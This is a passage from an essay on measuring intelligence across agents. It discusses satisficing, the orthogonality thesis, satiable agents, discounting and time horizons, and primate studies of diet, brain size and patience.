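The observer also decides where the agent ends and its problem begins. A ball that rolls straight down a hill reaches the bottom far sooner than one that moves at random. If we count gravity as a restriction on the ball's moves, the random searcher is subject to it too, and the ball has no advantage. But the amoeba's chemistry also pushes it towards food in a fairly predictable way, and if we count that as a restriction, the amoeba's advantage shrinks as well. K is high only if we treat the chemistry as the amoeba's way of searching, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the formula.

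When two agents face the same problem, the estimate of how long random search would take doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose one opens the three-dial lock in 10 tries and another in 100, so that their K values are 2 and 1. If the observer had described the problem so that random search took a million tries, the values would be 5 and 4. The gap stays at 1 because the first agent needs a tenth as many tries however long random search takes. But in that case we could compare the tries directly, without K. Ranking the flatworm above the amoeba, by contrast, depends on how long each would have taken by chance, and for the flatworm that is a guess about a search lasting billions of times the age of the universe.

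## Whether simple or quickly satisfied goals make an agent less intelligent

A honeybee seems to want much less than a person does, and a thermostat, if it wants anything, wants less still. One could rank them lower for that reason alone, since curing a disease appears to take more intelligence than keeping a room warm. One could also admire an agent that gets everything it wants with little effort, or hold that an agent's goals have nothing to do with its intelligence.

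### The case for "less" and the case for "more"

An agent can reach easy goals without much ability, so its success is poor evidence of ability. It may also never develop abilities that it doesn't need. People lose skills they don't practise, and because large brains use a lot of energy, natural selection tends not to preserve them in animals that gain nothing from them. This argument is weaker for a machine, because a designer can give it abilities that its goals don't require.

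The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that modest aims can be sensible. People and other animals rarely have the time, information or computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough and then stop. Simon called this "satisficing". In one of his examples, a creature needs only food, which lies in scattered heaps. It can see a short way ahead and survive for some time between meals. If food is common enough, it can wander until it sees some, then go there and eat, without comparing heaps or planning a route.

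Stopping early can be the best policy even for someone who would like more. Suppose that a person is looking for a flat, and that each flat they view is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points to them. Each viewing costs them 2 points in time and trouble. If they take the first flat above some threshold, the average results are:

| Threshold | Viewings | Value of flat | Value minus cost |
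|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 60 | 57.5 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −100.5 |

The best threshold is 80. Holding out for a nearly perfect flat works very badly, and settling for 20 is also a mistake. The person who stops at 80 would gladly take a better flat if they could find one without more searching, so their desires aren't modest. Satisficing can therefore be intelligent, but this doesn't show that modest desires are.

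The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's idea of "ecological rationality" is that a simple rule can work very well in surroundings that suit it. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating where the ball will land. Capuchin monkeys may do something similar when they forage. *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter* (Hirsch, Kays and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the monkeys found fairly efficient routes to food by following simple rules rather than planning several steps ahead.

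An agent that uses such a rule gets good results with little computation, which counts in its favour if intelligence includes efficiency. But those results depend partly on the agent's surroundings. The fielder's rule does not help find a ball that has rolled under a hedge, and an agent that had only this rule would do badly on any measure that covers a wide range of environments.

### Simple, easy and short-lived goals

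Both cases sound more persuasive than they should because "simple goal" can mean a goal that is simple to state, one that is easy to reach, or one that soon lapses. These often come apart:

| Goal | Simple to state? | Easy to reach? | Lapses once reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a room at 20°C with a working heater | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beat the world chess champion once | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lay a table according to a ten-page plan | No | Yes | Yes |
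| Keep a country at peace | Yes | No | No |

A simply stated goal can require a lot of ability, as in chess. Alexander describes the rewards for a chess environment in one line: 1 for the winning move, −1 for a losing one and 0 for everything else. To earn the reward, an agent has to deal with openings, traps and endgames, though the description mentions none of them. The difficulty comes from the rules and the opponent, so a stronger opponent makes the goal harder even though its description stays the same.

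How hard a goal is to achieve also depends on the agent's body and surroundings. Finding water is much easier beside a river than in a desert, and a camel can go without it for longer than a person can. We can therefore infer little about how much ability an agent needs from its goal alone.

Goals that don't last can be as hard to achieve as any others. Someone trying to get out of a locked room will stop once the door opens, but may need great ingenuity to open it. Wanting something only briefly is also different from impatience, which means valuing rewards less the later they come.

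A goal can be simple to describe, quickly satisfied, or easy to achieve, and only ease is much reason to think an agent is less intelligent. An agent whose goals are all easy has little use for great ability, but one whose goals are simple to describe or quickly satisfied may need a lot of it.

### Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends.

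An AI system might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. These goals seem pointless to us, but a system could pursue them with great skill, perhaps by inventing better ways to survey beaches or designing faster computers. Bostrom adds that such a system would be easier to build than one with human-like values, so a machine may have a simple goal because that was easier for its builders, not because its intelligence is limited.

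Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold very complex goals or the processing power to let them guide its decisions. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter its own mind might not stay intelligent for long.

Although a detailed set of goals is some evidence of intelligence, because it takes memory to store, a simple goal is not evidence of low intelligence. An intelligent agent might even simplify its goals on purpose. Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to delete part of a goal if that part takes a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision.

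Some philosophers object that reason can judge goals as well as the means to them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about future pain normally, except for pain on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. If intelligence includes the ability to see that, a sufficiently intelligent agent could not keep the preference, and perhaps it could not devote itself to counting sand either. Critics of orthogonality similarly argue that if moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible.

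Bostrom replies that Parfit's character could still be excellent at predicting and planning, for example by efficiently scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. An agent could likewise be very good at achieving its ends while lacking any faculty needed to grasp moral truths. Bostrom therefore doesn't have to decide whether Parfit is right about rationality.

This reply depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, and someone who thinks intelligence includes wisdom about which goals to pursue can reject it. They would rank the sand counter as less intelligent because its goal is worthless. But they would have to say which goals are worthless before ranking any agents, and a simple goal that has value, such as relieving pain, would not count against an agent.

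The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with the view that agents with simple or quickly satisfied goals tend to be less intelligent. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and many possible agents never come to exist. Evolution, for example, may have produced few highly intelligent animals with very easy lives, because such animals would gain little from their intelligence. Deciding whether it did requires evidence about actual animals, which the thesis doesn't provide.

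### An agent that stops when it has enough

A satiable agent stops pursuing reward once it has reached a set amount. Alexander compared such agents with insatiable ones by treating environments as voters that choose between them. Given any agent and a target r, the satiable version behaves exactly like the original until its total reward reaches r. After that, it only takes the action "skip", which earns no reward in the environments Alexander considers here.

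If rewards are never negative, the original agent never ranks below its satiable version. Both have the same total when the satiable version stops. After that, the satiable version adds nothing and the original adds zero or more, so the satiable version can't finish with a higher total in any environment. The two may still tie, for instance if the original hardly ever reaches r.

The result depends on the assumption that skipping earns nothing. If an environment rewarded rest, as a hot afternoon might reward an animal for lying in the shade, the version that stopped could earn more.

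It can also come out ahead if environments hand out punishments. Suppose r is 1, and there are two environments. Both pay an active agent 1 at first, but one then pays 3 and the other takes 3 away:

| Environment | Original's total | Satiable version's total |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1, then 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Pays 1, then −3 | −2 | 1 |

If the two environments are equally common, both agents average 1. The original has the higher average if the generous environment is more common, and the satiable version does if the harsh one is more common. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer the satiable version even when its average is lower. For example, if the generous environment comes up six times in ten, the original averages 1.6 but ends up at −2 four times in ten. Alexander concludes that which agent is more intelligent should depend on how averse to risk we are.

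Attitudes to risk may not belong in a measure of intelligence. Neither agent in the example can tell the two environments apart. The satiable version avoids the punishment only because it has stopped trying, and it would also have stopped if 3 more points were available. An agent that noticed a warning sign could continue in the generous environment and stop in the harsh one. It would earn 4 points in the first and 1 in the second, an average of 2.5 if the environments are equally common. Its advantage over both of the other agents would come from understanding its situation.

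A satiable agent can also rank above a different agent that never stops. Suppose no single reward exceeds 1, and agent B ties with the version of itself that stops at 10. That version can overshoot its target by at most one reward, so its total is always below 11. Because of the tie, B's total must also be below 11 in enough environments to decide the vote. Alexander proved that if agent A outranks B, the version of A that stops at 11 does too. In the environments where B stays below 11, A has already passed B if it reaches 11, so it can stop. Where A doesn't reach 11, its satiable version behaves just like A. Alexander left open whether the same result holds for Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence.

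All these comparisons score the satiable agent on reward it no longer wants. If its goal is only to reach 1, its own-goal score is perfect in both environments in the table, and it loses nothing by missing the extra 3. Its common-goal score still depends on how much more reward the tester offers.

An agent's perfect score on its own goal doesn't show much ability either, because an agent with a target of 0.01 may reach it by accident. But until it stops, the satiable version does exactly what the original does, and it is just as good at earning the first point. It also still contains everything the original would have used to earn the rest, and changing one number, r, would make it start again.

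Someone could build another agent that can earn only the first point. If it then skipped forever, it would behave identically in these environments, and a tester watching the two agents would not know that one of them could have continued. To find out, the tester would have to raise the target or offer something the agents still wanted.

### Howler monkeys and spider monkeys

If simple or quickly satisfied goals make an agent less intelligent, animals whose food is easy to find should tend to have less cognitive ability. The anthropologist Katharine Milton found a possible example on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where she began studying monkeys in 1974. *Diet and Primate Evolution*, her article in Scientific American, describes the work.

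Howler monkeys and spider monkeys are about the same size, live entirely in trees and eat mostly leaves and fruit. But howlers rely on young leaves and eat almost nothing else when fruit is scarce, while spider monkeys look for ripe fruit all year. According to Discover's *Gut Thinking*, fruit often made up 90 per cent of spider monkeys' diet, and still made up more than half when it was scarce.

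Ripe fruit is harder to find than leaves. Each tree has ripe fruit for only part of the year, and trees of one species may stand far apart. Howlers usually visited one or two large fruit trees a day, while spider monkeys often visited five, ten or more. Milton found that a spider monkey's brain weighs about twice as much as a howler's, and proposed that the larger brain helps the spider monkey remember where the trees are and when their fruit will ripen.

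Howlers deal with the problem of food partly through digestion. When Milton fed the monkeys small plastic markers, the first ones took about 20 hours to pass through howlers and only four to pass through spider monkeys. Howlers have a longer and wider colon, where bacteria have time to break down the fibre in leaves, and this may provide as much as 31 per cent of their energy. Leaves are an easy goal only for an animal with a gut like this, which a spider monkey doesn't have.

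This fits well with the view that simple or quickly satisfied goals make an agent less intelligent, but it compares only two species, and they differ in other ways too. Spider monkeys split into small, changing groups to search for food, and have to recognise one another and interpret calls from far away. Howlers mostly stay together. The spider monkey's larger brain might therefore have more to do with its social life than with finding fruit.

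### Diet and brain size across primates

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) tested the idea on more than 140 non-human primate species, while most earlier studies had used fewer than 50. According to the American broadcaster KPBS (2017), fruit eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf eaters, after allowing for body size and for how closely the species were related. Species that lived in larger groups did not have relatively larger brains.

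DeCasien (2017) notes in *Food for thought* that there are at least two ways to explain a link between eating fruit and brain size. Finding fruit and getting it out of its skin may take more thought than eating leaves. Fruit is also richer food, so it can help supply the energy for a brain that evolved for some other reason. Only the first explanation supports the idea that harder goals produce more intelligence. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) favours the second. It reports a correlation of 0.415 between changes in the share of fruit in the diet and changes in relative brain size, and states that brain tissue uses about 20 times as much energy as other tissue.

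Later studies have disagreed about whether the link is reliable. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested every combination of six possible influences on brain size, including fruit, group size and lifespan, across 40 species. Fruit had a statistically significant link with total brain size in 26 of the 32 combinations that included it, and narrowly missed significance in the other six. But it had no significant link in any of the 32 with the size of the neocortex, the part of the brain most often associated with reasoning. They repeated DeCasien's analysis with updated figures for diet and other factors, and the link with fruit was no longer significant. When they used different brain measurements instead, group size became significant.

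A result that stops being significant may still reflect a real effect, especially in a small sample. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that diet appeared in all the best-fitting models of primate brain size, though it found some support for social life as a factor too. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) studied 128 species with a method that allows for the time brains take to adapt to a new way of life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain.

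Grabowski and colleagues think that eating leaves made primates' brains smaller, rather than that eating fruit made them larger. Leaf eaters need a big digestive system, which takes energy that could otherwise go to the brain. They also suggest an alternative closer to Milton's idea. The ancestors of many primates may have needed large brains to find fruit, and species that switched to leaves no longer needed them. Both accounts predict smaller brains in leaf eaters, so comparing brain sizes can't show which is right.

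Hirsch and colleagues tested more directly whether larger brains help animals find fruit. They put tracking collars on spider monkeys, capuchins, and two relatives of the raccoon, kinkajous and coatis. For part of the year on Barro Colorado, all four species depend heavily on the fruit of one kind of tree. The researchers used drones to map these trees, whose purple flowers are visible from the air, and analysed the routes of 42 animals. They measured efficiency as the time an animal was active in the fruit trees divided by the distance it travelled that day.

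The larger-brained monkeys were no more efficient than the other animals. Coatis, whose brains weigh less than half as much as spider monkeys', spent an average of 138 active minutes a day in the trees and travelled 3.5 kilometres, compared with 119 minutes and 3.1 kilometres for spider monkeys. All four species visited far more of the trees than animals moving at random would have.

This counts against the idea that larger brains evolved to plan better routes to fruit. It doesn't exclude Milton's suggestion that larger brains help with timing, because the trees were all fruiting in the same season. The researchers couldn't tell how much fruit each animal ate per minute. Because every species in the study was seeking fruit, the results can't show whether leaf eaters have less ability.

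Behavioural tests would be better evidence than brain size, and a few of them concern diet. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of how well animals resist impulses, describes a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species in which those with more varied diets tended to do better. Among pheasants, however, the birds with poorer scores on similar tests ate a wider range of foods. *Where and what?* (2019) reports an experiment in which 14 monkeys of three species were offered fruit in boxes on trees. When all the fruit was the same, the species that naturally eat more fruit were more inclined to start where the boxes were close together. This difference disappeared when the fruit they liked best was in the scattered boxes.

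### Why brain size is weak evidence of intelligence

Larger animals generally have larger brains, but a cow's larger brain does not make it more intelligent than a raven. Wartel and colleagues estimate that body size explains more than 90 per cent of the variation in brain size among primates. Researchers usually study the remaining variation, assuming that brain tissue beyond what the body needs contributes to intelligence.

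The ranking then depends on how they make the correction. A common measure, the encephalisation quotient, divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body size. These are the figures that Hirsch and colleagues give for their four species:

| Species | Brain weight | Encephalisation quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Spider monkey | 105 g | 2.93 |
| Capuchin | 70 g | 4.16 |
| Coati | 44 g | 1.16 |
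| Kinkajou | 33 g | 1.87 |

The spider monkey has the heaviest brain, but the capuchin has the highest quotient. The coati and the kinkajou also change places.

Brain size also doesn't measure how a brain is organised. Birds tend to have smaller brain cells than mammals, so a raven's brain can hold more cells than its weight suggests. Besides solving problems, brains do things like process smells and control limbs, and a species may have a large brain because one of these functions takes up much of it. Hirsch and colleagues note that the hippocampus, which is important for navigation, has not expanded in the larger-brained primates.

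Even a perfect measure of an animal's brain wouldn't show what the animal could do if its needs changed. Howler monkeys' brains may be too small to keep track of twenty fruit trees, or the monkeys may be able to learn this but rarely have a reason to. We can't tell which by weighing their brains, but we might be able to with an experiment that gave them a reason to remember the trees.

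## Whether short time horizons make an agent less intelligent

A person who spends a month's wages in the first week may not care what happens in the other three, or may care a great deal but have failed to work out that the money would run out. The person's time horizon is short in both cases, because only near-future outcomes influenced what they did. They planned badly only in the second case, but their bank statements would look the same in both.

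A monkey that takes two food pellets instead of waiting ten seconds for six may be unable to anticipate the six, or it may prefer to eat now.

### Discounting

Formal models use a discount factor, g, between 0 and 1, to describe how much an agent cares about later rewards. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by g for each step it must wait. Legg and Hutter give the example of a reward of 0.7 when g is 0.95. The reward is worth 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42, to the agent now if it is ten steps away, but only about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away.

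The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − g), which comes to 20 steps when g is 0.95 and 100 steps when g is 0.99. This is a rough guide and not a cut-off, since an agent with a horizon of 20 steps still gives a reward 20 steps away more than a third of its full value. Some tasks need a longer horizon than others. Legg and Hutter think that a horizon of five is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. (METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" for the length of the tasks a model can complete, which is not the model's own horizon in this sense.)

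A low discount factor can be a correct judgement about the world. If thieves have a 5 per cent chance each day of finding a seed that a jay has hidden, the chance that the seed is still there after n days is 0.95ⁿ. A jay that wanted only to eat as many seeds as possible should therefore use a discount factor of 0.95 per day. A jay that ignored the thieves would look more patient, but it would be underestimating the risk of losing the seed.

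Inconsistent discounting is harder to defend. *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience* (Rosati, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) reports that most people would rather have 11 dollars in 31 days than 10 dollars in 30 days, but would rather have 10 dollars today than 11 tomorrow. No single discount factor fits both choices, because it would reduce the value by the same proportion for each extra day. Someone with these preferences may plan to wait for the 11 dollars and then take the 10 on day 30, which is a failure by their own standards whether the plan or the change of mind was right.

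### When the slow starter wins

Legg and Hutter compare two agents in the same environment. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. The other spends 80 steps exploring, earning 0.2 a step on average, and then knows how to earn 1.0 at every step. Their total rewards are:

| Steps | Quick agent | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

The explorer earns 0.7 less per step than the quick agent for 80 steps, which puts it 56 behind. It then earns 0.1 more per step, so it needs another 560 steps to catch up. A tester who stops after 100 steps will rank the quick agent first, and one who stops after 1,000 will rank the explorer first. A tester who never stops but discounts later rewards will prefer the explorer only if the discount factor g is above about 0.998, which means a horizon of about 600 steps.

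The totals do not show which agent cares more about the future. The quick agent may have cared just as much but decided 0.9 was good enough, or it may not have suspected that anything better existed. If it knew the test would last 100 steps, it was right not to explore.

### The playground slide

Another of Legg and Hutter's examples separates the two kinds of short horizon more clearly. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide and can either rest or climb. Resting at step k pays 2^(−k−4). Climbing pays nothing, but at the next step the agent slides down whatever it does, which pays 2^(−k), where k is now the number of that later step. The rewards begin like this:

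| Behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total if continued forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Climb, then slide, and repeat | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

Climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting. But an agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom, because climbing brings no immediate reward. This includes the simple learner that keeps a table of rewards, which climbs only when it happens to try a random action. An agent that adds up its next two expected rewards will climb.

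An agent may understand the game perfectly but discount heavily. Over the first two steps, resting twice is worth 1/32 + g/64 to this agent, while climbing and then sliding is worth g/4. The two are equal when g is 2/15, or about 0.13, and the agent prefers to rest when g is lower. All the rewards shrink at the same rate, so it faces the same choice at every later step and rests forever. It could not do better by its own values, although it collects less than a fifth of the available reward.

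The agent that can't look ahead and the agent that doesn't care about later rewards therefore behave the same. A tester could try to tell them apart by doubling the reward for sliding. For an agent whose g is 0.1, climbing and sliding would then be worth 0.05 and resting twice about 0.03, so it would start to climb. The agent that considers only its next reward would keep resting however large the reward for sliding was. An agent whose g is exactly 0 would also keep resting, so nothing in this game could show that it understood the slide.

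### Moving time into the environment

Legg and Hutter did not want a discount factor in their measure of intelligence. A fixed factor would set a horizon, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. Leaving the factor open would produce many definitions of intelligence, and they wanted one. They considered multiplying the reward at step i by 1/i², which gives an agent a planning horizon about equal to its age. They found this appealing because people aged k perhaps seldom plan for more than the next k years, though the planning horizon seems closer to a person's age at 20 than at 90.

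They instead capped each environment's total reward at 1 and let its rules determine when the agent gets it. The slide gives most of its reward in the first few steps, so a slow learner misses nearly all of it. Another environment might give nothing for a thousand steps and then give 1 if the agent has finished a task by then. In both, the agent's result is its total reward.

This still leaves a decision about time. A tester could turn the task of the quick agent and the explorer into two environments, one lasting 100 steps with every reward divided by 100, and one lasting 1,000 steps with every reward divided by 1,000. The quick agent would score 0.90 in both, while the explorer would score 0.36 in the short one and 0.94 in the long one. Universal intelligence includes both environments, so which agent ranks higher on this task depends on how much weight each version gets.

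An agent that rests because it discounts future reward heavily still gets only 1/16 from the slide, and the formula doesn't distinguish it from an agent that didn't understand the game. Like the tile collector, the impatient agent wants something other than total reward.

Alexander objects to building any discounting into a definition of intelligence. One could choose a different weight for every future step, so discounting involves infinitely many arbitrary decisions, and Alexander knows of none that are intrinsically related to intelligence.

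This seems right about the discount factor itself. Raising g from 0.1 to 0.9 would make the agent at the slide start climbing but would not change what it understood. Longer time horizons could still correlate with intelligence in practice if only capable agents can have distant goals, or if caring about the future leads agents to become more capable.

### The cognitive light cone

The biologist Michael Levin proposes comparing very different minds by how far their goals reach. In the talk *TAME video my recording trimmed*, he says that every agent has a "cognitive light cone", a region of space and time that contains all the goals it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains the events that a signal from a given point could reach.

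In Levin's example, a tick follows the local concentration of a chemical and has almost no memory or foresight. A dog has some of both but will never care what happens in the next town two weeks from now. A person may work towards world peace, or be depressed that the Sun will burn out in billions of years. The cone depends on what an agent tries to bring about, not on how far it can sense, so looking at a distant star through a telescope does not enlarge it.

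Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, contrast a bacterium that tracks the sugar around it with people who try to stabilise world food prices over the next century. They expect that, as a first approximation, agents with larger cones, whose goals extend further in space and time, can solve harder problems. One advantage of this idea is that it applies to agents that share no task or ancestry, and even to groups of cells. If a salamander loses an arm, its cells rebuild it and stop when the arm is complete, which is a much larger goal than any single cell has.

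But cones differ in shape as well as size. Pezzulo and Levin point out that a honeybee may pursue goals across a fairly large area but only over a short time. A gardener who cares about one small garden, but plans it decades ahead, has a cone of the opposite shape. Neither cone contains the other, so cones have only a partial order unless someone decides how many metres count as much as a year. Pezzulo and Levin add further dimensions, including the complexity of an agent's goals and the variety of means it has for reaching them, and they accept that an agent can be strong on one dimension and weak on another.

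The bigger difficulty is an agent with distant goals and poor means of reaching them. Someone might hope to bring about world peace within a century and spend every day writing letters that nobody reads. A surgeon in the middle of an operation may be thinking only about the next six hours. The surgeon's work takes more skill, even though the letter writer's goal is far larger. One could reply that world peace falls outside the letter writer's cone because the letter writer is not really able to pursue it. But then an observer has to judge how capable people are before drawing their cones, so the cones can't be used to measure capability.

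Levin also suggests in the talk that an agent's intelligence is roughly proportional to how well it can delay gratification by temporarily moving away from its goal. This is closer to a measure of ability. An animal that sees its goal on the other side of a barrier may have to walk away from it to get around. The surgeon makes a wound to heal the patient, and the agent at the slide gives up a reward to climb. Such a detour can take a second or a year, so an agent can be good at detours without caring about the distant future.

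### Whether patience makes an agent more capable

There is a good argument that patience usually increases intelligence over time, because it gives an agent a reason to gather resources. One agent might collect one unit of food per step with its bare hands, while another spends ten steps making a tool and then collects two per step. Both have collected 20 units by step 20, and by step 100 the toolmaker has 180 units while the other agent has 100. The tool isn't worth making for an agent with a discount factor below about 0.93, or a horizon of about 15 steps.

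Learning a skill, storing energy and winning allies all take effort now and help with many goals later. If two agents start with the same abilities, the more patient one will therefore tend to have more knowledge and better equipment after a while. Alexander could accept this, since a discount factor may affect how intelligent an agent becomes even if it is not part of intelligence.

Short-lived agents are an exception. An agent that is certain to live for only 15 steps gets 15 units with its bare hands and 10 if it makes the tool. It should not make the tool, even if it cares about every step of its life equally. An adult mayfly lives for about a day, so it is no sign of bad planning that it does nothing about next month. (It may also be unable to plan for next month, but its behaviour is not evidence of that.)

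The light cone is hard to draw for the same animals. Suppose an insect lays its eggs on a plant its larvae can eat. Its cone extends past its own death if its goal is to feed the larvae, but is tiny if its goal is only to lay eggs when it smells the right leaf. We have to decide which goal the insect has before we can draw the cone, and its behaviour alone can't settle that.

Patience is also less useful to an agent that can't tell a good investment from a bad one. If the tool works only one time in ten, an agent that makes it will have 99 units on average by step 100, slightly fewer than an agent that never considered the future. Similarly, a person who saves for thirty years in a fraudulent scheme ends up poorer than someone who spent the money. An agent can also be too patient. If it always prepares and never collects, it gets nothing. An agent that cared about all future times equally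 might use up all its resources in a hopeless attempt to survive the end of the universe.

### Monkeys that wait for food

Psychologists have measured patience in many animals by offering them a small reward now or a better one later. Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The ecology and evolution of patience in two New World monkeys*, tested six cotton-top tamarins and five common marmosets. Each monkey chose between pulling a tool that brought two food pellets immediately and one that brought six after a delay.

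If a monkey preferred the six pellets in a session of ten choices, the researchers made the delay a second longer in the next session, and if it preferred the two pellets, they made it a second shorter. They continued until they found the delay at which the monkey valued the two options equally, which averaged 7.9 seconds for the tamarins and 14.4 for the marmosets. The most patient tamarin, at 9.8 seconds, waited less than the least patient marmoset, at 10.0.

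Brain size does not explain the difference, since the two species have almost the same ratio of brain to body weight. They also live in similar groups and raise their young similarly. But marmosets spend about 70 per cent of their feeding time on gum, compared with 14 per cent for a close relative of the cotton-top tamarin. Marmosets get gum by scratching bark and waiting for the sap to flow, while tamarins eat more insects, which may escape if a monkey hesitates. The monkeys in the experiment grew up in captivity and had never had to find food in these ways, so Stevens and colleagues suggest that feeding on gum led marmosets to evolve more patience.

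The marmosets' patience did not clearly get them more food. Stevens and colleagues calculated the delay at which both options supply the same amount of food per second, including the time it takes to eat. This was 8.6 seconds for the tamarins, close to how long they waited. For the marmosets it was 6.6 seconds, and they waited more than twice as long. By this measure the tamarins, the less patient species, chose more efficiently, although the calculation leaves out the pause between choices, and including it would make waiting look better.

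The marmosets may also have liked the food more. If a marmoset valued six pellets more than three times as much as two, it would wait longer without being any more patient. Stevens and colleagues thought this unlikely because they used a monkey's weight for its size as a sign of motivation, and it was not related to how long the monkey waited. But with five or six animals of each species, they could easily have missed such a relationship.

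The order of the two species also depends on whether the animals have to wait or travel for the larger reward. In *Will travel for food* (2005), Stevens, Rosati and colleagues placed the larger reward further away instead of delaying it, and the tamarins were willing to travel further for it than the marmosets were. Wild tamarins also range over larger areas than wild marmosets.

### Apes and people

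Rosati and colleagues used a similar procedure with five bonobos and five chimpanzees, offering them two grape halves immediately or six after a delay. Bonobos valued the options equally when the delay was 74.4 seconds, and chimpanzees when it was 122.6 seconds. *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes* later reported a smaller difference in the same direction. With a two-minute delay, chimpanzees chose the larger reward 55 per cent of the time and bonobos 47 per cent.

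Rosati and colleagues think ecology may explain this too. Chimpanzees live where fruit is patchy and unpredictable, and they hunt and use tools to extract food, while bonobos live in richer forests. The bonobos waited about as long as would get them the most food over a whole session. The chimpanzees waited longer than that, so once again the more patient animals were not more efficient.

The researchers then compared 19 chimpanzees with 40 people from Harvard and a research institute in Leipzig. The people chose a favourite snack, such as raisins or chocolates, and could have two pieces at once or six after two minutes. When neither option was delayed, both species usually took six. When the six were delayed, the chimpanzees still took them 72 per cent of the time in their first session, but the people did so only 19 per cent of the time.

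Nobody would conclude that the chimpanzees were more intelligent than the people from Harvard. The people understood a delay of two minutes, but preferred doing something else to waiting for four raisins. Another 20 people, offered 20 cents at once or 60 cents after two minutes, waited 57 per cent of the time. On a questionnaire about hypothetical sums, the answers implied that people would wait up to 172 days to get 60 dollars instead of 20. The same species can have a horizon of less than two minutes or of nearly six months, depending on what is on offer and whether people can do something else while they wait.

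The animals' results look equally odd if we treat them as real discount factors. If six pieces of food are worth three times as much as two, the delay at which an animal values them equally implies a value of g for each second:

| Species | Delay | Implied g per second | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin | 7.9 s | 0.87 | 8 s |
| Common marmoset | 14.4 s | 0.93 | 14 s |
| Bonobo | 74.4 s | 0.985 | 68 s |
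| Chimpanzee | 122.6 s | 0.991 | 112 s |

A tamarin that really discounted food at this rate would value a meal a minute away at about 1/4,000 of a meal now, so it would rarely cross the forest to reach a fruit tree.

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, tested whether such results carry over to other situations. Four rhesus monkeys made the standard choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Between these choices, they played a computer game in which they decided when to leave one patch of food for another. The monkeys were much more patient in the game, where their behaviour was close to the best possible. A monkey that was unusually patient in one task on a given day was no more likely to be patient in the other. Blanchard and Hayden concluded that the standard test is a poor measure of how animals value time.

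### Whether animals that wait are better at other things

Jeffrey Stevens later compared results from 13 primate species. According to Innovations Report's *Primates and patience*, species with larger bodies, larger brains, longer lives and larger home ranges tended to wait longer. ENN's *Patience, self-control and delayed gratification* reports that Stevens also looked for a relationship between patience and cognitive ability but did not find one. Body size may explain the pattern, since large animals use energy more slowly for their size and can go longer without food.

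Comparisons within a species avoid some of these problems, because the animals have similar bodies and diets. They also allow researchers to separate choosing to wait from being able to keep waiting. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, a review, calls tests of the first kind "delay choice" tasks and tests of the second kind "delay maintenance" tasks. (Tests of whether an animal can hold back a movement, such as reaching for food behind a clear barrier, measure something else again, as *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues.)

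Paglieri and Addessi (2011), in *Why Capuchins Monkeys (Cebus apella) Have the Patience of a Saint*, found that capuchin monkeys chose the delayed reward about as readily as chimpanzees and bonobos. But an animal may point at the larger pile of food because it can't resist, and it can't change its mind after choosing. Beran, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Can Wait, When They Choose To*, addressed this with a "hybrid" task. If the animal chooses the larger reward, the pieces arrive one at a time, and delivery stops as soon as it eats any. Capuchins often chose the larger reward in this task but failed to wait for all of it, while chimpanzees were much better at waiting.

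Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees the hybrid task and a set of other tests, such as comparing quantities and following someone's gaze, that did not directly measure self-control. The researchers ran the hybrid task with gaps of 3, 10 and 20 seconds between pieces of food. With each gap, the chimpanzees that were best at waiting once they had chosen to wait tended to score highest on the other tests. How often a chimpanzee chose the larger reward was less closely related to its scores on those tests.

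Of these studies, Beran and Hopkins's provides the best evidence on the difference between caring about the future and being able to act on it. A chimpanzee's preference for the later reward revealed less about its other abilities than its success in waiting for that reward did. But an ape that is calm around people or keen on food might do well at both waiting and the other tests, so the study may partly have measured willingness to work with an experimenter.

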